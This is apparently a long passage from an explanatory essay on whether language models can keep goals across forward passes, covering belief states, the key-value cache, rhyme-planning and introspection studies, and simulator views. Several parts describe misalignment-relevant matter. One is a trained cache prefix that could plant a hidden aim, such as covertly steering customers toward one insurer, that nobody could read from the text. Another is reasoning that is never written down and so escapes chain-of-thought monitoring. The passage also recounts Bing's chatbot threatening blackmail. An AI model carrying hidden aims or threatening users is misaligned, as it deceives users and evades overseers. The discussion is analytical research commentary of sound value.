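Suppose an agent picks fruit. It tosses a fair coin to choose between goal A, filling its basket with apples, and goal B, filling it with berries. It remembers the result, and at each step it picks the fruit that suits its goal with probability 0.9 and the other fruit with probability 0.1.

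A stateless imitator has no coin and no memory, and can read only the list of fruit picked so far. At each step it calculates how likely it is that an agent with this record has goal A, and sets its own probabilities to match. With an empty list, both goals are equally likely and it picks an apple with probability 0.5. After one apple, the probability of goal A is 0.9, because apple-seekers pick an apple first nine times as often as berry-seekers do. The imitator therefore picks another apple with probability

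$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

| Fruit picked so far | Probability of goal A | Probability that the next fruit is an apple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apple | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Apple, apple | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| Apple, apple, apple | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| Apple, berry | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent with the coin picks three apples in a row with probability $0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365$. The imitator does so with probability $0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.890$, which is also 0.365. If it ignored the list and picked each fruit with equal probability, the result would be 0.125. Kuhn's theorem guarantees that the agent and the imitator also match on every other sequence of apples and berries. The theorem applies because we can treat the agent as drawing its mistakes in advance along with its goal, so that each complete plan specifies a fruit for every step.

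The imitator starts with no preference for either fruit. Its first pick is random, but that pick goes on the list, which makes the same fruit more likely next time. After a few dozen steps, one goal almost certainly dominates, and from then on the imitator picks the matching fruit about nine times in ten. An observer who saw only the basket would have as much reason to attribute a lasting goal to the imitator as to the original agent.

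Before the first pick, the original agent already has a goal and the imitator does not. An agent can therefore match the outcomes of a commitment without having made one. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proves that agents which see only the public dialogue cannot keep a consistent secret (see "Choices that are never written down").

They also differ if the list is inaccurate, for example because someone has tampered with it. After three apples, the original agent has almost certainly chosen goal A, and because it stores that goal privately, three forged entries for berries would not affect it. The imitator would go back to a probability of 0.5. The same would happen if someone forced it to pick three berries and the list did not show that those picks were forced.

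### Belief states inside transformers

The imitator's steady picking is enough for it to have a goal under the behavioural account. The representational account also requires something inside the imitator to represent the goal and guide its choices. The quantity in the middle column of the fruit table could serve as that representation if a network actually computed it, and researchers have looked for similar quantities in transformers.

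Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple random process that moves between states nobody can see and emits a token at each move. An ideal observer who knew how the process worked would still have to infer its current state from the tokens. The observer's probabilities for the hidden states make up the belief state, $\eta$, and each new token $x$ changes it as follows:

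$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The fruit-picker is a simple case in which the hidden state is the goal and never changes. Its belief state starts at (0.5, 0.5). An apple multiplies the two numbers by 0.9 and 0.1, which gives (0.45, 0.05), and dividing by the total gives (0.9, 0.1), as in the table.

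In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. When Shai and colleagues plotted its possible belief states in a triangle, the points formed a fractal. They trained a transformer only to predict the next letter, then looked for the belief states in the 64 activations of its last layer. A linear regression found a plane in the activation space where the same fractal appeared. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong text, the points collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the pattern on the data.

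Another process produced two random digits and then a third that depended on both. It had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next digit. A network that only had to predict the next digit could have merged those states, but the transformer largely kept them separate. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but were a much poorer match for distances between next-digit probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). This matters for goals because steering towards a distant outcome requires information about more than the next token.

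The transformer had no separate store that carried the belief state forward, so it computed each belief state from the tokens. But these networks were tiny, and the regression, like any probe, did not show whether the network used the information.

Newer work has addressed both weaknesses. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer each process from the string alone, and their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. The best regression for each combination of model and process recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers edited the activations to insert a belief state from a different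 history, the predictions shifted to fit the inserted belief. Inserting a random belief state did not move the predictions towards the same target.

The models' predictions were less impressive than their activations. Qwen3.5-9B, the model the study examines most closely, was typically about as accurate as a simple predictor that used only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the extra information in the belief state affects anything beyond the next token. Their results are good evidence that ordinary language models recompute a hidden state from the text, but weaker evidence that such a state guides behaviour over many steps.

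In the experiment closest to the fruit-picker, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026, *Beliefs in feedback*) trained a transformer on exchanges between two artificial agents. Each agent responded to the other and updated an internal memory that did not appear in the text. The transformer represented its beliefs about the two memories in separate parts of its activations, and a regression recovered these beliefs almost perfectly ($R^2$ of at least 0.992). Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another history closed about 98% of the gap between the old prediction and the ideal prediction for the new belief. Such edits worked less well for some of the other processes the researchers tried.

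A transformer can therefore track an agent that has a memory without having a similar memory itself. In these experiments, the transformer only predicted the agents' behavior. A chatbot or a coding agent also acts on its predictions, and its actions become part of the record. The same process turned the imitator's guesses about a goal into consistent picks (see "Goals held in the text of a conversation").

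### History that no longer fits in the context

If the imitator can see only the last fruit it picked, it picks the same fruit again with probability 0.82, whatever it picked earlier. On average it switches fruit after five or six picks, so over a long day its basket ends up half apples and half berries, while the original agent's would be about 90% one fruit. A longer window makes switches rarer, but with any fixed window the imitator eventually makes enough mistakes in a row to switch to the other fruit.

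The length of the window matters less than what is in it. If the lamp's circuit reads only the last five lines of an unmarked roll, it counts five every time and never lights the lamp again. If the roll is marked, two lines are always enough. Similarly, a single line at the top of the list saying "fill the basket with apples" would help the imitator more than a thousand old picks, as long as the line stayed in view.

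A machine with a stored state has an advantage because it keeps only what it needs. After a million presses, the lamp's counter still needs only three values, while the paper roll has a million lines. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* points out that real agents can't retain histories of unlimited size, so they have to maintain a finite summary. Developers of language-model agents often replace old context with a written summary for this reason (see "Memory that outlasts a conversation").

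Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, measured what happens when small models, with up to 4 billion weights, lose access to earlier tokens. When they recomputed the activations of earlier tokens as needed instead of storing them, the models produced exactly the same text, because the key-value cache is only saved computation (see "What the key-value cache carries from one token to the next"). They also tried five methods that save space by permanently discarding some of those activations, one of which keeps only a recent window. With these methods, only 5% to 28% of the tokens matched the original text. This measure is strict, because one changed word can alter all the wording after it without changing the text's purpose. But the models' probabilities had also changed a lot, so the loss affected more than the choice of words.

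### Recomputing the state in one forward pass

Even with a complete history, the function needs enough time to work out the current state. In the shell game, a performer hides a ball under one of several cups and swaps the cups. A spectator who follows the right cup has to remember only where it is now. A function that receives a written list of the swaps has to work through the whole list each time somebody asks where the ball is. The list can keep growing, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to process it with.

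Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so a network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, handling a thousand swaps in ten rounds instead of a thousand. Ehrlich and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2023) on how many layers a transformer needs to track the state of a finite state machine. But Viriyasuthee notes, citing a 2020 result by Hahn, that transformers are weaker than recurrent networks at recognising the patterns that finite state machines can check. Recurrent networks are an older design that carries an internal state from token to token.

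Some states take much less computation to recompute than others. The fruit-picking imitator needs only one number, the count of apples minus berries. If that number is $k$, the probability of goal A is $9^k / (9^k + 1)$, regardless of the order of the picks. Separate representations can also reduce the computation. For two interacting agents with three memory states each, where one agent can take three actions, the formulas of Ehrlich and colleagues give 26 dimensions for a joint representation of the beliefs and 10 for separate ones. The difference grows rapidly with the number of agents.

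A language model can also write down intermediate results. Once the text contains "the ball is now under the left cup", later passes need to process only the swaps since then, though they can still fail to use the text correctly. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, Pereira and Zuidema (2026) found that transformers working on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, can represent the puzzle accurately but fail to maintain that representation as they write out their reasoning. Performance partly recovered when the researchers inserted the earlier representation back into the network, which suggests that the models had lost information they had previously computed correctly.

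## What the key-value cache carries from one token to the next

The key-value cache keeps much of what a transformer computes at one token available at the next, although the Tower of Hanoi experiments suggest that a model can still lose a result it has already computed. Apart from the growing text, little else carries over between forward passes, so if a model has an aim it has not written down, the cache is the natural place to look for it.

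### Queries, keys and values

To sensibly continue the sentence "The suitcase did not fit in the car because it was too big", a model has to work out that "it" means the suitcase. At every layer, the network has a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which contains the results of the layers below. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,560 numbers.

An attention layer multiplies the list for each token by three tables of weights, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value. The key works like the label on a folder, and the value is what the folder contains. The query describes which labels matter to the current token. For "it", a useful query would match the keys of earlier nouns. If $h_j$ is the list at token $j$, then

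$$q_j = h_j W_q, \qquad k_j = h_j W_k, \qquad v_j = h_j W_v$$

The layer then compares the query at the current token, $t$, with the key of every token up to and including $t$. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, which gives a score for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the layer uses these shares to mix the values:

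$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{result}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. The formulas leave out some details, such as a rotation of the queries and keys that marks each token's position. Suppose that only three tokens matter for "it", and that after division by $\sqrt{d}$, "suitcase" scores 2, "car" scores 1 and "because" scores 0. Their shares are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of the result comes from the value at "suitcase". The layer adds the result to the list for "it". Each layer runs several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel.

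The next layer computes new keys and values from the updated lists. After a few layers, the value at "it" can include the information that "it" refers to the suitcase. When attention at a later token draws on that value, it retrieves this information along with the pronoun.

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token cannot change the keys and values of the tokens before it. The software can therefore store and reuse them. It doesn't need to store the queries, because each query is used only at its own token.

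### Why the cache adds no information

The cache is large. In Gemma 3 4B, each of the 34 layers stores four keys and four values for every token, each key or value has 256 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes:

$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes}$$

The cache takes up about 136 KB per token, whereas three bytes would be enough to identify the token itself. Yet a computer could recompute the whole cache from the weights and the text, since the keys and values depend on nothing else.

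When Qasim and colleagues removed the cache, all six of their models wrote the same 30 tokens as before under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Without the cache, the software had to run the whole text through the network again for every new token, which took between 1.7 and 3.8 times as long.

A shortcut that rebuilds the keys and values layer by layer from the residual stream worked perfectly in five of the models but failed in Gemma. In 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, attention covers only a recent window of text, and the stored keys depend on where a token falls within that window. The shortcut used each token's position in the whole text, so it produced the wrong keys. Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would achieve. The failure came from the shortcut and is not evidence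 of extra information in the cache. A token's place in the window also follows from the text, and Gemma matched on all 30 tokens when the software ran the text through the network again.

Rounding is a more general complication, because computing with the cache adds numbers in a different order than computing without it. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which have only a few significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

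Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two methods in three models with 2 to 7 billion weights. With 16-bit numbers, the texts differed somewhere in all 31,500 pairs of runs. With 32-bit numbers, which are rounded much less, no tokens differed. This is good evidence that rounding causes the effect, but its size is uncertain because two of their experiments give estimates about a hundredfold apart for how far the 16-bit probabilities moved. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a related test on 59 maths problems for which a small model chose different tokens in two 16-bit formats. When the researchers gave each version the other's cache, it chose the other version's token in 47.5% of cases in one direction and 35.6% in the other.

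The values in a stored cache can differ in their last digits from those in a recomputed one, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. There is no reason to think that a goal could persist in those digits, because they depend on details such as the order in which a chip adds numbers.

### Why the cache matters anyway

A writer on language models who uses the name Janus emphasises what the cache makes possible. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, summarise the argument in a prompt that they gave to a model. Information in a transformer moves in two directions: up through the layers at one token, and across from earlier tokens to later ones through the keys and values. It can take these steps in any order. To get from one point to another that is $m$ tokens later and $n$ layers higher, it can follow

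$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

different routes. For 30 tokens and 30 layers, there are about $10^{17}$. Janus concludes that the architecture does not prevent a model from using, or even reporting on, its own earlier internal states.

We can't infer much from the number of routes about how much useful information travels along them. The routes also never lead from a higher layer to a lower one, so a result from the top layer at one token can reach the lower layers at the next only as part of the text. But Janus's conclusion requires only that some routes work, and one does in the "suitcase" example.

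Janus's point is compatible with the results of Qasim and colleagues. Anyone with the text, the weights and enough time could reconstruct the whole cache. The computation for a single new token cannot, because it goes through a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat all the work the network did at earlier tokens. It gets the results of that work through attention. Deleting the cache would not change this, because the software would recompute the activations at earlier tokens and attention would use them as before.

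The limit that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe restricts a state that changes at every token. An aim that stays the same does not have to move up a layer each time, because attention at a much later token can directly access the place where the aim first formed, as long as it does so at a higher layer.

### An aim that the text would produce again

Suppose a model is writing a detective story, and by the end of the first page its activations represent the gardener as the murderer. The model could use those activations when it generates later tokens, and it might plant clues against the gardener long before it names him. An aim it had not stated would then affect what it wrote.

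But the activations at the end of the first page depend only on the weights and the text up to that point. Any copy of the model given the same page would also settle on the gardener, on any computer and on any day, apart from rounding differences. A random choice between the gardener and the cook could have a lasting effect only if it changed at least one word (see "Choices that are never written down").

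The activations at one step are among the inputs to those at the next. Birch objected that the earlier activations do not determine the later ones, which is true only in the sense that they do not determine them completely. If a model was planning a theft when it wrote "I'll look at the accounts first", later tokens can draw on the activations that represented the plan. The model may still fail to use them, or later text may lead it to do something else.

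In the software people use, each forward pass leaves keys and values in a cache. Premise 2 of the argument against lasting goals, that a pass keeps nothing once it ends, is therefore false of that software. The software could delete the keys and values and compute them again, so a sceptic could reply that they don't count. But recomputing them would also restore any aim they carried that the text doesn't state.

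### Planning a rhyme

Several research groups have studied rhyming couplets to find out whether models form unspoken aims. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line. A model could choose that word early and write the rest of the line to lead up to it, or it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although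 the researchers had expected it to improvise.

When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features had also made "like" more probable, which sets up a comparison. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" changed the probable last word again when the researchers did it at the line break, but had no effect at any other token.

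They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence that the model can plan a line, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model had no plan in the others or their tools missed it. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present cases where it worked.

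### When a representation counts as a plan

A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict, and a probe could probably find the next few numbers in its activations. That would not show that the model was planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore propose a definition based on causes. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word or idea that does two things:

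- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later, and not merely as the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". This could be forward planning, but it is probably not backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

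Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer "accountant" needs "an" before it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when the answer required it. When the researchers switched off the features that represented the planned word, "an" became less likely, and when they made those features five times stronger in cases a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. These models therefore plan, but the plan has to last for only one word.

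The researchers found less planning in couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When they replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the second line took the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so there was some forward planning. But the words in the middle of the altered line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

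In the larger models, the rhyme seemed to have little influence on most of the line. Near the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active, and attention retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line. This is closer to forming a goal again whenever a cue appears than to keeping it active throughout.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to plan. A model learns to predict each word of an existing text, so if it wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway and the mistake does not affect what follows. Training in which a model continues from its own words might reward planning more.

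### Whether the plan is at the line break

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights in *What's the Plan?* and reached a more generous conclusion. They measured the average difference between a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added this difference to a single token of a new poem. Before the change, one model followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After it, the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

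In another test, Maar and colleagues gave each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to supply the last word. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained some preparation for the rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models.

However, they made the change at whichever position worked best, and in most models that was the last word of the first line. Changing the activations at "wing" is a lot like replacing "wing" with "night" in the text. A model that looked up the rhyme only at the end of the second line would also switch to the new rhyme, though this would not explain why the words in the middle changed. The experiment shows that the first line influences the whole second line, but the model need not have formed a separate plan between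 the two lines.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. The probes did well on the largest models, so those activations contained information about the rhyme. To test whether the models used it, they took activations from a poem whose first line ended in a different word, inserted them at one position in the original poem, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other poem's first line.

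At the last word of the first line, the intervention worked in every model family once the models had about 3 billion weights. At the line break, it clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of cases at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other 13 models the effect was close to zero, even where the probes had found the rhyme. Those models still used information from the rhyming word itself.

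In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads carried produced the other rhyme in 57% of cases, while changing random sets of heads had no effect. They used only five pairs of poems, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between this model and the other models is too wide for the small sample to explain.

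Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B therefore appear to form a plan at the line break, whereas most of the open models refer back to the earlier text as they write. Later tokens use activations from earlier ones in both cases, but those activations contain a decision that goes beyond the text only in the first case. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Models have since become better at reasoning without writing the steps down, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

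### A planted word that the model accepts as its own

An experiment in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) shows later tokens drawing on something like an earlier intention. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He planted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

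Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern of activations that represents "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. The text was the same, but the model now accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. He tested 50 combinations of sentence and word. Adding the pattern after the planted word did not have a similar effect. He also used patterns for unrelated words to check that the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

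A model could judge a planted word by working out from the text alone what it would have produced. Lindsey's result suggests that these models also refer back to their earlier predictions, using what he calls "cached computations on prior token positions". He thinks a fairly simple mechanism could do this, such as attention heads that check whether a word agrees with the prediction before it.

A model has some protection against forged replies, even though it has no private record of what it wrote. When a programmer sends a forged conversation, the network predicts each word from the words before it, so a forged word that clashes with the prediction can stand out. The model does not remember writing something else, and a copy that had never seen the conversation could detect the same clash.

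Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the cache from the text even more clearly. Using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, they kept the wording of the first exchange fixed and added the pattern for a concept, such as death or music, while the cache for that exchange was being built. They then stopped adding the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a thought. When the prompt included Janus's argument and a summary of Lindsey's work, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without this material, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

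Some of the increase may come from a general disturbance, because the answers to tricky factual questions also shifted, by as much as 25.8 percentage points. But a general disturbance would not explain why the researchers could often tell from the model's activations which of nine concepts they had added. With the most informative of 24 prompts, they could identify "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread". Other researchers doubt that results like these show self-awareness, but the experiment is relevant here even if they don't. The text was identical with and without the injection, so only the cache could have carried the concept into the second exchange. If the software had deleted the cache and recomputed it from the text, the concept would have disappeared.

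### How long these aims last

A rhyme is a short-lived aim. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for the planned word were active only at the line break, and the next couplet needs a different rhyme. The "intention" in Lindsey's experiment was a single word, and it mattered for only one further question.

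Claude's plan for a rhyme satisfies the representational account of goals while it lasts, because the model chose different words when researchers changed the plan. There is also some evidence that such plans are steady, as the behavioural account requires. Hanna and Ameisen gave their models lines that were partly written under the influence of a different rhyme, then stopped interfering. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. But the first line was still in the context, and it would have indicated the rhyme even if the models had no plan.

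The architecture does not limit an aim to one line. Attention can reach back thousands of tokens, so an aim that formed early in a long reply could affect its end. These experiments do not show that this happens, and the effect would be harder to sustain as the text grew, because attention would have to pick out the right activations from many more. If the earlier text dropped out of the context, the aim would normally be lost too.

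A new conversation starts without the old cache. A company may keep a cache to save time on later requests that begin with the same text, but any aims it contains are the same ones that reprocessing the text would produce. An aim that recurred across conversations would have to depend on something they all shared, such as the weights or a standing instruction.

### Caches that come from training

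Developers can train keys and values for a cache directly instead of computing them from text. In prefix tuning, which Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang introduced in 2021, they leave the model's weights unchanged and place trainable keys and values before the user's text. They run the model on examples of a task and adjust these keys and values until the model does the task better. Attention then uses them as if they belonged to earlier tokens.

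There may be no text that can produce such a cache. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and the cache entry for the first token in a text depends only on which token it is, so text can produce only about 262,000 different entries for that position. But an entry contains 69,632 numbers, and the number of possible combinations of their values has more than 300,000 digits. Training can in principle reach combinations that no token would produce.

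Developers could use this to give a model an aim that appeared nowhere in its instructions, such as steering every customer towards one brand of insurance. The aim would persist across every conversation they loaded the prefix into. Because nobody could recover it from the text and the ordinary weights, it would be an exception to the rule that the cache adds no information.

Training would put such an aim in the prefix beforehand, so it would not be one that the model had formed during a conversation and kept to itself. Later conversations don't change the trained keys and values. In this respect, a trained prefix works like a small set of additional weights (see "Goals held in the weights").

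## Goals held in the text of a conversation

Developers usually give a model a goal by writing it in the context, and few do so by training a cache. The text stays in the context, where every later forward pass can use it, so a model that acts on it at each step can keep working towards the same outcome for hours.

### Instructions, plans and characters

A company might tell a model to book its staff the cheapest flights that arrive before noon. Developers usually state such a goal in a system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the context. Anyone with access to the prompt can read the goal, and it remains there even if the model books an expensive flight by mistake.

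The model may then write, "First list the airports within an hour's drive, then compare fares." It wrote this sub-goal itself, and later passes can use the sentence just as they use the company's instruction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this kind of planning as common in current agents, but warns that an agent may not carry out its plan. Drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. An agent comparing fares might look up one airline's baggage rules, then compare baggage rules in general, and finally recommend a suitcase instead of a fare.

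A character's past behavior can also imply a goal. If the transcript shows the assistant choosing the same expensive airline five times and praising it each time, a reader might suspect that the assistant earns a commission. A model that continues the transcript may book that airline again, because such an assistant probably would. No single sentence states the goal, so a developer cannot remove it by deleting one.

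Users sometimes create implied goals by accident. In February 2023, people reported that the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine had threatened one user with blackmail and declared its love for another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) attributes such episodes to stories in the training text. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a conversation that starts to resemble one can lead the model to play the rejected lover. A system prompt describes the intended character only briefly, and a long conversation can add to that description or override it.

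### How behaviour becomes evidence for a goal

The imitator that picked apples or berries had no goal at first and acquired one from its own list of picks. The same thing can happen in any text whose author might have one of several goals. An ideal predictor, whose probabilities were always correct, would base each new sentence on how likely each goal was given the text so far. That sentence would then be evidence for some goals over others.

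In a story, Maria finds a wallet on a bus, and she is equally likely to return it or keep it. Suppose the next sentence has her look inside for an address with probability 0.4 if she means to return the wallet and 0.1 if she means to keep it, or 0.25 overall. If the software samples that sentence, the probability that she means to return the wallet rises to 0.8. If it samples any other, the probability falls to 0.4. The average of these, weighted by their likelihood, is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the starting probability. An ideal predictor therefore doesn't make either goal more likely on average, but each sentence it adds makes some of her possible goals more likely, and the rest of the story builds on that.

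An instruction makes one goal very probable at the start, but later behaviour can still be evidence against it. Suppose a system prompt tells an agent to maximise profit, and the odds are 999 to 1 that it will. Suppose also that an agent that has abandoned profit is ten times as likely to buy a certain low-emission stock as one still pursuing it. After three such purchases, the odds that the agent is still pursuing profit are about even, although the instruction hasn't changed. Developers train chat models to prioritise instructions, so real models may not follow this arithmetic, but it shows why a record of lapses could lead to more of them.

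### The simulator view

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, Janus proposed thinking of a language model as a simulator. On this view, the model works like a law of motion. Newton's laws take the present positions and speeds of a rocket, the Earth and the Moon and determine where each will be a moment later. The laws stay the same throughout the flight and favour no destination, yet the rocket may be heading for the Moon. The model's weights correspond to the laws and the text to the positions and speeds, so goals belong to the characters in the text, as the destination belongs to the rocket.

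On the simulator view, the sceptic is right that the stateless function has no goals of its own. But this does not rule out persistent goals, because the characters it simulates last as long as the text does.

Shanahan and colleagues develop the idea, using Janus's word "simulacra" for the characters. They compare a chatbot to an actor playing a part, but consider a performer in improvised theatre a closer match, because an actor studies one character in advance and a language model does not commit itself to one. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions (see "Choices that are never written down"), but they take no position on whether the network represents the characters internally.

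Because the software draws tokens at random, the same opening can lead to different characters. A user who regenerates a reply may get one in which Maria pockets the wallet, and the story then continues with her as a thief. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible continuations as a branching tree, and any actual conversation follows a single path through it. A goal that forms along one path does not affect the others.

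### Model, character or conversation

Shanahan and colleagues make the clearest case for locating the goal in the character. They write that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions". A user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has not exposed the model's true personality, because the same model can play a saint in the next conversation. They reject the idea that a hidden agent plays all these characters to serve its own goals.

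However, their argument concerns base models, which have learned only to predict text. They say that it is unclear how further training affects the metaphor, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. Companies now give chatbots and agents a lot of further training, much of which rewards particular outcomes. A model that favours the same outcome whatever character it plays would no longer resemble a law of motion (see "Goals held in the weights").

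Chalmers instead locates the goal in the conversation. To avoid the dispute over whether language models really want anything, he defines a "quasi-desire", which a system has if people can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire. Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concedes quasi-desires are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has a quasi-desire to cover the floor.

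Chalmers attributes these quasi-desires to a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation history from the one before. He prefers this to attributing them to the particular computers that run the model, because one computer serves many users at once and a conversation can move between computers without the user noticing. He also prefers it to attributing them to the abstract model, because a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation without apparently replacing the entity the user is talking to. A quasi-desire can therefore persist through a change of hardware or even of model, provided that the history is passed on and the behaviour still fits the quasi-desire.

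Congdon largely accepts threads but doubts that they are as coherent as Chalmers suggests. Software could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and Congdon expects the text would still make sense, even though only the text would connect the steps. Congdon also objects that a single prompt can turn a helpful assistant into a villain, or into a program that outputs only code. Congdon thinks a quasi-belief or quasi-desire that one line can reverse is a context-dependent prediction and hardly a psychological state.

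This objection does not rule out lasting goals in a conversation, since people also change their minds when they hear something new. But a goal that any passing remark could reverse would be of little use for predicting behaviour. Several groups have measured how much pressure a goal in the text can withstand.

Keeling and Street go further than Chalmers. In *What's it like to be a chat?* (2026), they argue that the user and the model create the character together, each predicting what the other will say. They compare this to two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard devoted to her. The bard's devotion is not Callum's own desire, and it depends on what both players say and remember. In the same way, Keeling and Street locate a chatbot character's mind partly in the user's brain and partly in the computation of one or more models. They think this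 answers Birch's worry about data centres, because the character is not contained in any one copy of the model.

They call such a character a "real pattern", a term from Dennett. Their example is the glider in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small shape that travels across the grid as different cells light up. No cell moves, but keeping track of the glider helps predict what the grid will do. A goal could similarly persist through a conversation while separate forward passes produce the tokens. The shared-mind account suits a chat better than an agent that works alone for long periods, because much of what such an agent reads is software output, such as stock prices or failed tests, rather than messages from someone trying to understand a character.

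### Whether it matters who holds the goal

Shanahan and colleagues grant that the difference between having goals and playing a character who has them "starts to look a little moot" once an agent can act in the world. They seem right when it comes to predicting harm within a single conversation, since a person defrauded by an agent playing a thief still loses their savings.

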